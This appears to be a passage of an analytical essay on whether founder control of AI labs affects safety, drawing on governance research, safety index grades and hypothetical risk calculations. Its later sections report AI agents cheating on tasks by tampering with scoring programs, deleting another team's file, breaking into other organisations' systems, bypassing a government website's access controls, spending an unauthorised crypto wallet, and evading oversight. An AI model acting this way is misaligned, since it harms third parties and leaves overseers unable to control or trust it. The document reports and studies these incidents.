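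A shortage of computing power is dangerous too, and Anthropic told investors that it had underestimated its needs. Its founders may be as keen to keep control as other founders, but they can't keep competing without large fixed payments.

### Decisions that need no second approval

Companies with powerful chief executives had more volatile returns mainly in industries that gave those executives a lot of freedom. Leaders of AI labs have that freedom, since they choose what to train, how much to spend on it and when to release it. Musk, Zuckerberg and DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng can also make these choices without fear that shareholders will remove them. Results at their labs should therefore vary more. However, the estimates of 6 to 22% more share volatility came from ordinary listed companies and may not apply to AI.

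At Anthropic, it depends on how independently the founders think. If *n* people have an equal say, each person's estimate has a typical error of *σ*, and the correlation between their errors is *ρ*, the typical error of the joint decision is

$$\sigma\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}}$$

If seven founders average their judgments and their errors are unrelated, the standard deviation of the group's error is 0.38*σ*, where *σ* is the standard deviation of one founder's error. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, it is 0.91*σ*, hardly better than one person deciding alone. Anthropic's founders had worked together at OpenAI and started the company because they shared a view of AI, so their errors are probably correlated.

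Giving power to outsiders can also produce extreme results. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) examines "guardians", who choose their own successors and can put a mission ahead of investors' interests. Fried and Reiter know of only three companies where guardians had a mission that conflicted sharply with profit from the start: OpenAI, Anthropic and the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's.

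When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it let a self-perpetuating board protect the company's social mission. In 2021, the directors announced that they would not renew the agreement with their Israeli licensee. Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value in the dispute that followed. Unilever then gave the licensee everything it needed to sell the ice cream permanently, against the directors' wishes.

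Fried and Reiter see the same pattern in OpenAI's dismissal of Altman in 2023. The directors endangered the investors' money, Altman returned, and the most safety-minded researchers eventually left, some to start potential competitors. Three companies are too few to show how often guardians fail, and researchers who leave may still do useful safety work elsewhere. But the cases show that guardians, like founders, can make serious mistakes. Earlier critics mostly worried that such directors would do too little. Levine Schnur and Ofir (2026), whom Fried and Reiter cite, expect the directors' influence to be "largely symbolic" because they lack shareholders' backing.

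### When good results can't offset bad ones

An investor with shares in every lab can average out their gains and losses. Harm to the public doesn't average out, because a disaster at one lab is no smaller when the other labs do well. Anthropic has warned investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The company added that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic incident. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10 to 25%.

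The number of labs makes errors of judgment more dangerous. Suppose five labs each develop a model that is too dangerous to release. As in the earlier example, one person mistakes a bad project for a good one 30% of the time, and two people who must both agree do so 9% of the time. If the labs make their mistakes independently, the chance that at least one releases its model is:

| Labs that require a second approval | Chance of at least one dangerous release |
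|---|---|
| None | 83% |
| One | 78% |
| Four | 52% |
| All five | 38% |

The percentages are invented, but they illustrate why better governance at one lab may do little for the public. Fried and Reiter reach the same conclusion by a different argument. They argue that companies without guardians will take up the profitable opportunities a guarded company drops.

A second approver also needs the power to block a decision. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, compare this to a rocket launch, where any station can stop the countdown by calling "no-go". They argue that at most labs, outsiders can ask questions, warn or publish, but can't stop anything. OpenAI is a partial exception, because its foundation's safety committee can block a release.

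### Why family motives scarcely apply

The olive mill owners gave up money to keep a business that carried their name, employed their relatives and could pass to their children. None of the labs has an heir lined up, and Dario and Daniela Amodei's children can't inherit the founders' special share in Anthropic. All seven Anthropic founders have also pledged to give away most of their wealth, which would leave less for their families to inherit. Fortune linked the pledge to Dario Amodei's concern that AI would concentrate wealth in too few hands.

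The results for heirs are no more useful, because they concern relatives who got a job they might not have won in open competition, whereas both Amodeis founded the company they run.

The labs do give up money for other non-financial reasons. Anthropic refused to give the US government permission to use its models for all lawful purposes, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using its technology. Like the mill owners, Anthropic accepted a financial risk to keep something it valued. The mills still aren't a useful guide to what an AI lab will refuse, because the theory of socioemotional wealth explains such choices by family ties, which had nothing to do with Anthropic's choice.

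### Extra votes and invention

The innovation advantage that Baran and colleagues found depended mainly on scarce funds and strong competition, and it faded within ten years of a company's listing. All four labs in the table face strong competition, but they differ in the other conditions.

| | SpaceX | Anthropic | Meta | Alphabet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recently sold shares to raise money | Yes | Yes | No | Not for lack of funds |
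| Time since listing | Under 1 year | Under 1 year | 14 years | 22 years |
| Founder as chief executive | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

A company is short of funds if it has less money than its plans require, even if it has raised a lot. SpaceX's share sale brought in about $86 billion before fees, and Anthropic's listing about $117 billion, but Anthropic's commitments are several times its cash. The usual explanation for the advantage is that founders can sell shares without losing control, and this applies to both companies.

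Even so, labs probably don't need unequal votes to raise money or invent. OpenAI has done both, though its chief executive owns almost none of the company and a foundation's directors can dismiss him. The votes at Anthropic don't fully protect its chief executive either, because the trust's directors can remove him.

The advantage also depended on inventive insiders. Anthropic probably meets this condition, since several of its founders are AI researchers. Meta and Alphabet listed long ago, so the evidence gives little reason to expect unequal votes to make them more innovative. Kim and Michaely's finding that mature dual-class companies fall behind suggests that unequal votes make them less innovative.

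### When faster invention makes things worse

Economists count extra patents as a benefit because a failed invention usually harms nobody outside the company. But an AI model can become more dangerous as it becomes more capable. Mills reports that Anthropic warned investors that its models' capabilities might advance faster than it could develop and test safety measures.

The labs are also developing ways to speed up their own research. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", which means using AI to build better AI, and notes that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't do this. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that this could increase the risk of people losing control of AI systems.

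Whether speed is worth that risk depends on what people stand to lose. Suppose faster development brings AI's benefits forward by one year but raises the chance of a catastrophe that would destroy the equivalent of 1,000 years of those benefits. The extra speed is then worthwhile only if it raises that chance by less than 0.1 percentage points. An earlier cure for a common disease would be a strong reason to accept some risk, but even a small increase in the chance of catastrophe can outweigh it.

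Some inventions make AI safer, and a lab may need powerful models to study how powerful models fail. Other inventions add to the danger. The dual-class studies can't distinguish between the two, because they count a patent on a monitoring method the same as a patent on a stronger model. So even if unequal votes did make labs more inventive, we still wouldn't know whether the public was better off.

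### Rivalry can override an owner's wishes

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build tools to slow AI development if necessary. Fortune (2026) reported that the signatories included Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the signatories said that "intense competitive pressure" prevented any lab from slowing down alone. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace in September, when Musk responded to Amodei's proposal with "Dario is right."

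Musk has the votes to slow xAI if he wants to, so if he doesn't, other shareholders aren't the reason.

Axios calls the race between AI labs a "classic prisoner's dilemma", in which each side does better by competing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither competed. Whether the race fits that description depends on how much the labs' owners fear a catastrophe. Suppose two labs face a 10% chance of causing one if both race, 9% if one slows down and 4% if both do. A lab that slows alone loses $6 billion, and one that races alone gains $6 billion.

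If the rival races, slowing down costs $6 billion and cuts the risk of a catastrophe by one percentage point, so an owner slows down only if they consider a catastrophe worse than losing $600 billion. If the rival slows down, racing gains $6 billion and adds five percentage points to the risk, so an owner who considers a catastrophe worse than losing $120 billion slows down too.

| How bad the owner considers a catastrophe | If the rival races | If the rival slows down |
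|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | Races | Races |
| $300 billion | Races | Slows down |
| $700 billion | Slows down | Slows down |

Only the first row is a prisoner's dilemma. An owner in the second row races today but would keep to an agreement if they could check that the rival was keeping to it. Owners' preferences therefore still matter under rivalry, but owners in the first two rows can't be told apart by their behavior until a rival slows down.

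Anthropic's public position fits the second row. It loosened its safety policy in 2026, and its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone" while competitors pressed ahead (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic has promised to pause if other leading developers verifiably do the same. The State of Brand, a business publication, objects that Anthropic gives up nothing by promising this, since the systems for verifying a pause don't exist and could take more than a decade to build. An owner in the first row could make the same promise. Helping to build those systems would be better evidence of sincerity, because an owner who intended to race regardless would have little reason to want them.

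Labs can slow down briefly without an agreement. Altman said OpenAI had to pause training its models after its agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026. A brief pause harms a lab less than falling permanently behind, and an owner's preferences may have more influence over it.

### Investors, suppliers and staff

Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that capital "bets on speed" and prevents the labs from slowing down. They cite an estimate that Anthropic entered computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. A lab has to keep paying under such agreements even if it delays its next model.

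For Anthropic, this limits a long slowdown more than a short one. Its cash in October and the proceeds of its listing come to about $248 billion, more than three times the commitments due in the first year. It could probably afford a year of slower growth, but not many years of paying for computers that customers weren't using.

Investors in private labs can also apply pressure through funding. Fried and Reiter cite Weiss (2025), who notes that venture capital funds provide money in stages and can use the next payment to push a company to give safety less priority. Anthropic is less exposed to this pressure now that it has sold its shares, though it may want to sell more.

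Staff can also limit an owner, because they can leave and continue an abandoned project elsewhere. OpenAI's directors lost in 2023 partly because employees threatened to move to Microsoft. OpenAI's charter requires its directors to consider only the mission on safety and security questions, so they can ignore investors on these, but they still need people willing to work there. The petition suggests that many employees would now support a slower pace, at least if other labs slowed down too.

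Owners who need little outside money, such as Zuckerberg, Alphabet's founders and Liang, face the same competition as other labs. But if all the labs agreed to slow down, these owners could comply most easily, and investors would be least able to make them speed up again.

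## What the evidence on compliance and harm says about AI labs

The compliance studies counted breaches of settled rules, such as American workplace safety rules, which inspectors have enforced for decades, and Italian competition law, which is the same for every cartel. Much of what governments and the public ask of AI labs is voluntary, and most of the binding rules are too new to have produced many cases. The studies are therefore some evidence of whether a founder-controlled lab will keep honest accounts, but much weaker evidence of whether it will test a model as thoroughly as it promised.

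### Safety rules that labs can rewrite

AI labs can change their own safety policies, whereas builders can't change the law on bid-rigging. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which a non-profit organisation grades AI companies, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause development unilaterally if their models became too dangerous. Only Meta has a single controlling founder, so the retreat isn't limited to one form of control. A count of broken promises would make these labs look more reliable than they are, because it would leave out the promises they withdrew. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the voluntary system began to erode before governments had a durable replacement.

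California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes some of these promises binding. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents to the state. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which equals about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

The law won't produce a record like those in the earlier studies, because each lab writes its own framework. A lab that promises twenty tests and skips one breaks the law, while a lab that promises only three and runs them all complies. The state will also publish the incident reports only as anonymous totals, so researchers won't be able to use them to compare labs. The Future of Life Institute lists New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 among other state laws in force or on the way. The European Union's AI Act may eventually allow better comparisons, since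 it sets the same duties for every developer of the most capable models.

For now, the most comparable record comes from American securities law. SpaceX, Meta, Alphabet, Microsoft and Anthropic all have listed shares, so they must follow the same accounting rules and correct serious errors publicly. The findings on founders and false accounts should apply to them about as well as to any other large company. But OpenAI and DeepSeek don't have to publish accounts, and even honest accounts don't show whether a model is safe.

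The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI offers a small comparison. In 2025, Meta refused to sign it and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, while Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft signed the whole code. Founders who can't be outvoted may find it easier to refuse, but signing a code doesn't guarantee that a company will follow it. The French lab Mistral also signed the whole code, and it came last in the Index.

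### Reputation in one town and around the world

American family firms had a better record on toxic emissions, particularly close to home. People in a small town know who owns the factory and broadly agree that poisoning the river is shameful. The owners see these people regularly and will pass the family's reputation on to their children.

A global founder is in a different position, partly because someone who loses money to an AI-written scam seldom learns which model wrote the message. The founder's audience also disagrees about what is shameful, since some people would blame a lab for releasing a dangerous model and others for falling behind China. A founder known for boldness may even gain admirers by taking a risk that appals other people.

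The earlier argument about tax implies that reputation should restrain founders most when their stakes are small. If skipping a safety test saved a lab $1 billion, Mark Zuckerberg's share of the saving at Meta would be about $140 million and Elon Musk's at SpaceX about $420 million, but each would bear all of the personal disgrace. However, the Italian cartel cases contradicted this prediction, which also assumes that the founder expects disgrace rather than praise for getting ahead.

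The Future of Life Institute publishes its grades partly to create "reputational pressure", so its results offer a rough test of whether bad publicity influences founders. Between the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh and, for the first time, didn't answer the institute's survey. The pressure seems to have worked on Meta at most, and even Meta's improvement may have another cause, because several labs published fuller safety frameworks as legal deadlines approached.

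The local reputation effect therefore probably doesn't carry over to AI labs. Founders need customers and staff to think well of them, but so do hired chief executives.

### Harm larger than the company

Most harm from AI is still small compared with the value of the company that causes it. Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion at its offer price, so its shareholders could pay for the damage from a hacked website or a mishandled medical record many times over. For harm on this scale, a large owner has the same reasons to be careful as a factory owner.

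The restraint weakens once the harm exceeds the company's value, because limited liability caps what shareholders can lose. If a company worth *V* causes a larger harm *H*, its shareholders bear at most *V*/*H* of the damage. The table shows this calculation for Anthropic, whose seven founders own about 13% of the company and would own about 2.6% after making the gifts they have pledged.

| Harm | Borne by all shareholders | Borne by founders with 13% | Borne by founders with 2.6% |
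|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5 trillion | 100% | 13% | 2.6% |
| $10 trillion | 11% | 1.4% | 0.29% |
| $100 trillion | 1.1% | 0.14% | 0.03% |

A larger stake often doesn't make owners willing to have the company spend more on safety. Suppose a safety measure would cut the chance of a $10 trillion disaster by 0.1 percentage points. The measure is worth $10 billion to society but only $1.1 billion to Anthropic's shareholders. Owners with 13% of the company receive 13% of the shareholders' benefit and pay 13% of the cost, so on financial grounds they would have the company spend up to $1.1 billion. Owners with 2.6% or 42% would choose the same limit.

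The size of an owner's stake matters when the owner wants something besides money. Suppose skipping a test would let the founders release a model first, and being first is worth $500 million to them, but skipping it would add a 1% chance of a disaster that destroys the company. If they own 13% of the shares, their expected loss from skipping the test is $1.4 billion, so they would run it. If they own 2.6%, the expected loss is $290 million, so they might skip it. Giving shares away therefore weakens the founders' financial reason to be careful, although people who give away most of their fortune may also care more about the public.

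Victims could recover less than these figures suggest. Much of a lab's market value comes from profits that investors expect in the future, and those could vanish after a disaster. A smaller lab also has less money to pay victims, so an accident that Alphabet could cover in full could be far beyond a start-up's means.

### Owners who would share in the catastrophe

Limited liability doesn't protect an owner from a disaster that kills everyone, so AI lab founders have a selfish reason for caution that the owner of a distant chemical plant lacks. But that reason may be too weak to make them cautious enough.

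Suppose a project would earn a founder $5 billion and raise the chance of human extinction by 0.1 percentage points. Even a founder who valued their own life so highly that they would pay $1 billion to avoid that extra risk would still go ahead. If the world's 8 billion people would each pay $1,000 on average to avoid it, the project would cost them $8 trillion. The founder shares the danger with everyone but keeps much of the gain. Fear for their own life would make this founder refuse the project if it earned them less than $1 billion, but at $5 billion they would refuse only out of concern for other people.

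Dario Amodei has put the chance that AI leads to a catastrophe on the scale of human civilisation at 10 to 25%, yet Anthropic still builds frontier models. Its leaders may be right that stopping wouldn't help if other labs continued, but the danger to themselves hasn't been enough to make them stop.

Owners have even less of this restraint when the possible disaster is smaller. If a cyberattack shut down hospitals in several countries, a billionaire could probably still get good medical care. The closest evidence on owners who share in the harm is that private power companies, many of which belong to their customers, have lower emissions. But pollution is visible every year, and people can't learn in the same way from an event that might happen once.

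### How the labs score on safety

Seven outside experts graded nine companies for the summer 2026 AI Safety Index, using evidence from before 3 June. The grades cover six areas, from tests for dangerous capabilities to protection for whistleblowers, and range from 0 points for an F to 4.3 for an A+. The table shows the six labs whose control structures are described above.

| Lab | Does one founder control it? | Score | Grade |
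|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | No | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | No | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | Yes | 1.32 | D+ |
| xAI | Yes | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | Yes | 0.47 | F |

All three labs without a controlling founder scored higher than all three with one. Part of the gap comes from the scoring itself, because one of the 37 indicators is whether a company's legal structure puts safety ahead of profit. But the same three labs also led in each of the five areas that don't include this indicator.

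A selection effect could explain much of the gap. The people who started Anthropic and OpenAI said from the beginning that they were worried about dangerous AI, and this worry could have led them to limit investors' control and also to publish more safety research. In that case, changing Meta's voting structure would not make it resemble Anthropic. In addition, DeepSeek operates under Chinese law, which gives companies different reasons to publish safety documents.

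The grades depend heavily on disclosure too. The five companies that answered the Future of Life Institute's survey took the top five places, with the Chinese lab Z.ai fifth, and the four that didn't answer took the bottom four. Answering the survey counts towards the score, and the institute acknowledges that it has difficulty telling poor transparency from poor practice, so a careful but secretive lab could get an F.

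The reviewers found weak checks on executives at labs of both kinds. OpenAI's leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group, and it is unclear who at Google DeepMind could stop a release that executives wanted. Meta's framework gives its board no power over releases, while xAI hasn't said who makes safety decisions and has no oversight body. Labs of both kinds also faced serious allegations of harm. The reviewers criticised xAI over reports that its Grok model had produced sexual images of children on a large scale, and Meta over a $375 million jury finding on child safety. They also cited lawsuits that blame chatbots connected with OpenAI and Google for users' deaths.

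### Two models from one company

Tests of the models themselves depend less on what a lab publishes. In December 2026, the security start-up Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) says that cheating includes tampering with the scoring program and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. One agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

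The tracker averages the results of 25 scenarios. It gives these cheating rates, among others:

| Model | Company | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

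Grok's high rate is weak evidence against founder control, because rates also vary widely within Google. One Google model did worse than Grok, and Google's best and worst models are 54.8 percentage points apart, compared with 50.1 points between GPT-6.2 Astra and Grok 4.7. Page and Brin control Alphabet's votes in both cases, so the difference between the Google models must come from something else, such as how Google trained each one. A ranking of companies therefore depends on which models represent them. Gemini 4 Neon did better than Claude Opus 5 but worse than Claude Fable 5.2.

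The ranking also changes with the test. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the best at resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) covers cheating on cybersecurity tasks and describes its results as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss some cases. A Chinese-language summary, 茄子 (2026), *最新安全评估报告：GPT、Claude五款模型集体作弊，GPT-5.4比例最高*, gives rates of 11.4 to 14.1% for three OpenAI models and 7.8 to 9.1% for two Anthropic models. Those models are older than the ones at the top of Gray Swan's list, but the two companies rank in the opposite order.

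The wording of a task can matter more than the company that built the model in determining how often the model cheats. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. Strict warnings against cheating reduced the average rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, though four models cheated more when warned. A lab could therefore look much better or worse depending on the tester's instructions.

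Gray Swan has a conflict of interest as well. Its co-founder Zico Kolter chairs the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation, and OpenAI's model came first. Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to AI developers, although it pays for the public tests itself and has a written conflict-of-interest policy. These ties don't show the results are wrong, and Gray Swan has published its data so others can check them.

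### How little six labs can prove

In the Index, the three labs without a controlling founder took the top three places among the six. If control made no difference and every order were equally likely, we could still get this result by luck. The number of ways to choose which three labs come out on top is

$$\binom{6}{3} = \frac{6!}{3!\,3!} = 20$$

so a perfect ranking in the expected direction has a one-in-20 chance. If we would have been equally impressed by the founder-controlled labs taking the top three places, the chance of a perfect ranking is one in ten. Six labs can't provide stronger evidence than this, however large the differences between their scores. Had Meta and Google DeepMind swapped places, the chance of a result at least as favourable to labs without a controlling founder would have doubled to two in 20.

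The result also depends on which labs count as founder-controlled. Anthropic's founders have about 60% of the general votes, although a trust appoints most of the board. If we counted Anthropic as founder-controlled, the only labs without a controlling founder would be OpenAI and Google DeepMind, in second and third place. Two labs chosen at random would do at least that well about 27% of the time. If we instead added Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral and treated all three as having no controlling founder, the founder-controlled labs (Meta, xAI and DeepSeek) would come fourth, seventh and eighth out of nine. Three labs chosen at random would do at least that badly 19% of the time.

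By comparison, five labs chosen at random would fill the top five places once in 126 draws. Whether a lab answered the survey therefore predicts its rank much better than who controls it, though partly because of how the institute awards its grades.

Earlier editions of the Index add little independent evidence. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also took the top three places in the winter edition (Fortune, 2025), but mostly the same reviewers were grading the same companies. Testing more models doesn't help much either. Gray Swan's cheating test covers 20 models, but models from one lab share an owner, so ten from Google would still count as one observation of Google's ownership. With equal groups, we would need at least seven labs of each kind for the chance of a perfect ranking by luck to fall below 1 in 1,000, and there aren't 14 frontier labs.

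Researchers could learn more by studying a lab before and after a change of control, as they have studied companies whose founders died or that gave all shares equal votes. xAI's move into SpaceX isn't such a test, because Musk controlled both companies.

### Incidents that labs disclosed

Counts of AI incidents have the same weakness as records of corporate crime, because they depend on both how often something goes wrong and how likely anyone is to notice. When labs report on themselves, the count also depends on their willingness to publish. Suppose one lab has 100 incidents, finds 60 of them and publishes 30, while another has 300, finds 30 and publishes 3. The first lab's public record would list ten times as many incidents as the second's, though it actually had a third as many.

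OpenAI has begun to publish a record of AI incidents. On 16 September 2026, it published six reports under a new framework that covers unauthorised actions, attempts to evade oversight and unapproved coordination between AI systems, according to *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* (Hürriyet Daily News). A month later, its disclosure page described 19 cases. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most happened in May or June but that OpenAI discovered or disclosed them months later.

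One agent got around a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. Another found a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers hadn't given it and spent some of the money to complete its task. A list compiled in July would have left out both incidents. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to all of its evaluations and reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful results), so it may report more incidents in future even if its models behave better.

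Anthropic's count of incidents also changed after its first search. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The scan missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth case. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. That result is fairly reassuring about severe break-ins, but few labs may be willing to search so widely and publish what they find.

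In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described further, less serious cases, in which models had submitted sensitive forms on real websites or worked around restrictions to reach data. Anthropic judged that these cases had minimal effects. Published cases are a small part of what the labs are examining. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were looking into tens of thousands of security incidents.

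The disclosures could also overstate the danger. *Who's afraid of 'rogue AI'?* (Hussain, 2026) describes an investigation which claims that OpenAI and Anthropic exaggerated it while arguing for rules that only giant companies could afford. The labs might benefit from such rules, but they didn't control the timing of every disclosure. Faisal notes that the AI platform Hugging Face disclosed the July attack on its systems five days before OpenAI confirmed that its agents were involved. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the six days that its three outside researchers later spent at OpenAI investigating the attack.

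Outside testers have found problems at Anthropic too. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) discusses a British government test in which the company's model Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs (21%), affecting real people and organisations. The testers had deliberately allowed internet access, and the model ran without the cyber safeguards Anthropic uses for general releases, so this rate doesn't estimate how often customers would see such behaviour. Testers can examine a lab's unreleased models only with the lab's permission, which makes the most cooperative labs look worst.

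The proposed causes of these incidents don't clearly involve ownership. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, whom Forlini quotes, thinks OpenAI's automated graders rewarded cheating during training. The four break-ins by Claude models followed a configuration error that connected a supposedly isolated test to the internet. A controlling founder might put more or less pressure on staff to prevent such mistakes, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has one.

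Control may matter more for whether anyone reports a problem. In Japan, family firms with more relatives on the board were less likely to have accounting misconduct detected. Staff at a lab may also hesitate to accuse a founder whom nobody can remove. The Future of Life Institute found that only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblower policy. Its reviewers marked Meta down for enforcing an agreement that stopped a former employee from criticising the company, but they thought OpenAI and Google DeepMind had also treated whistleblowers worse than their policies implied. A lab may have few reported incidents only because employees kept quiet, and outsiders can't rule this out until they can search every lab's records in the same way.
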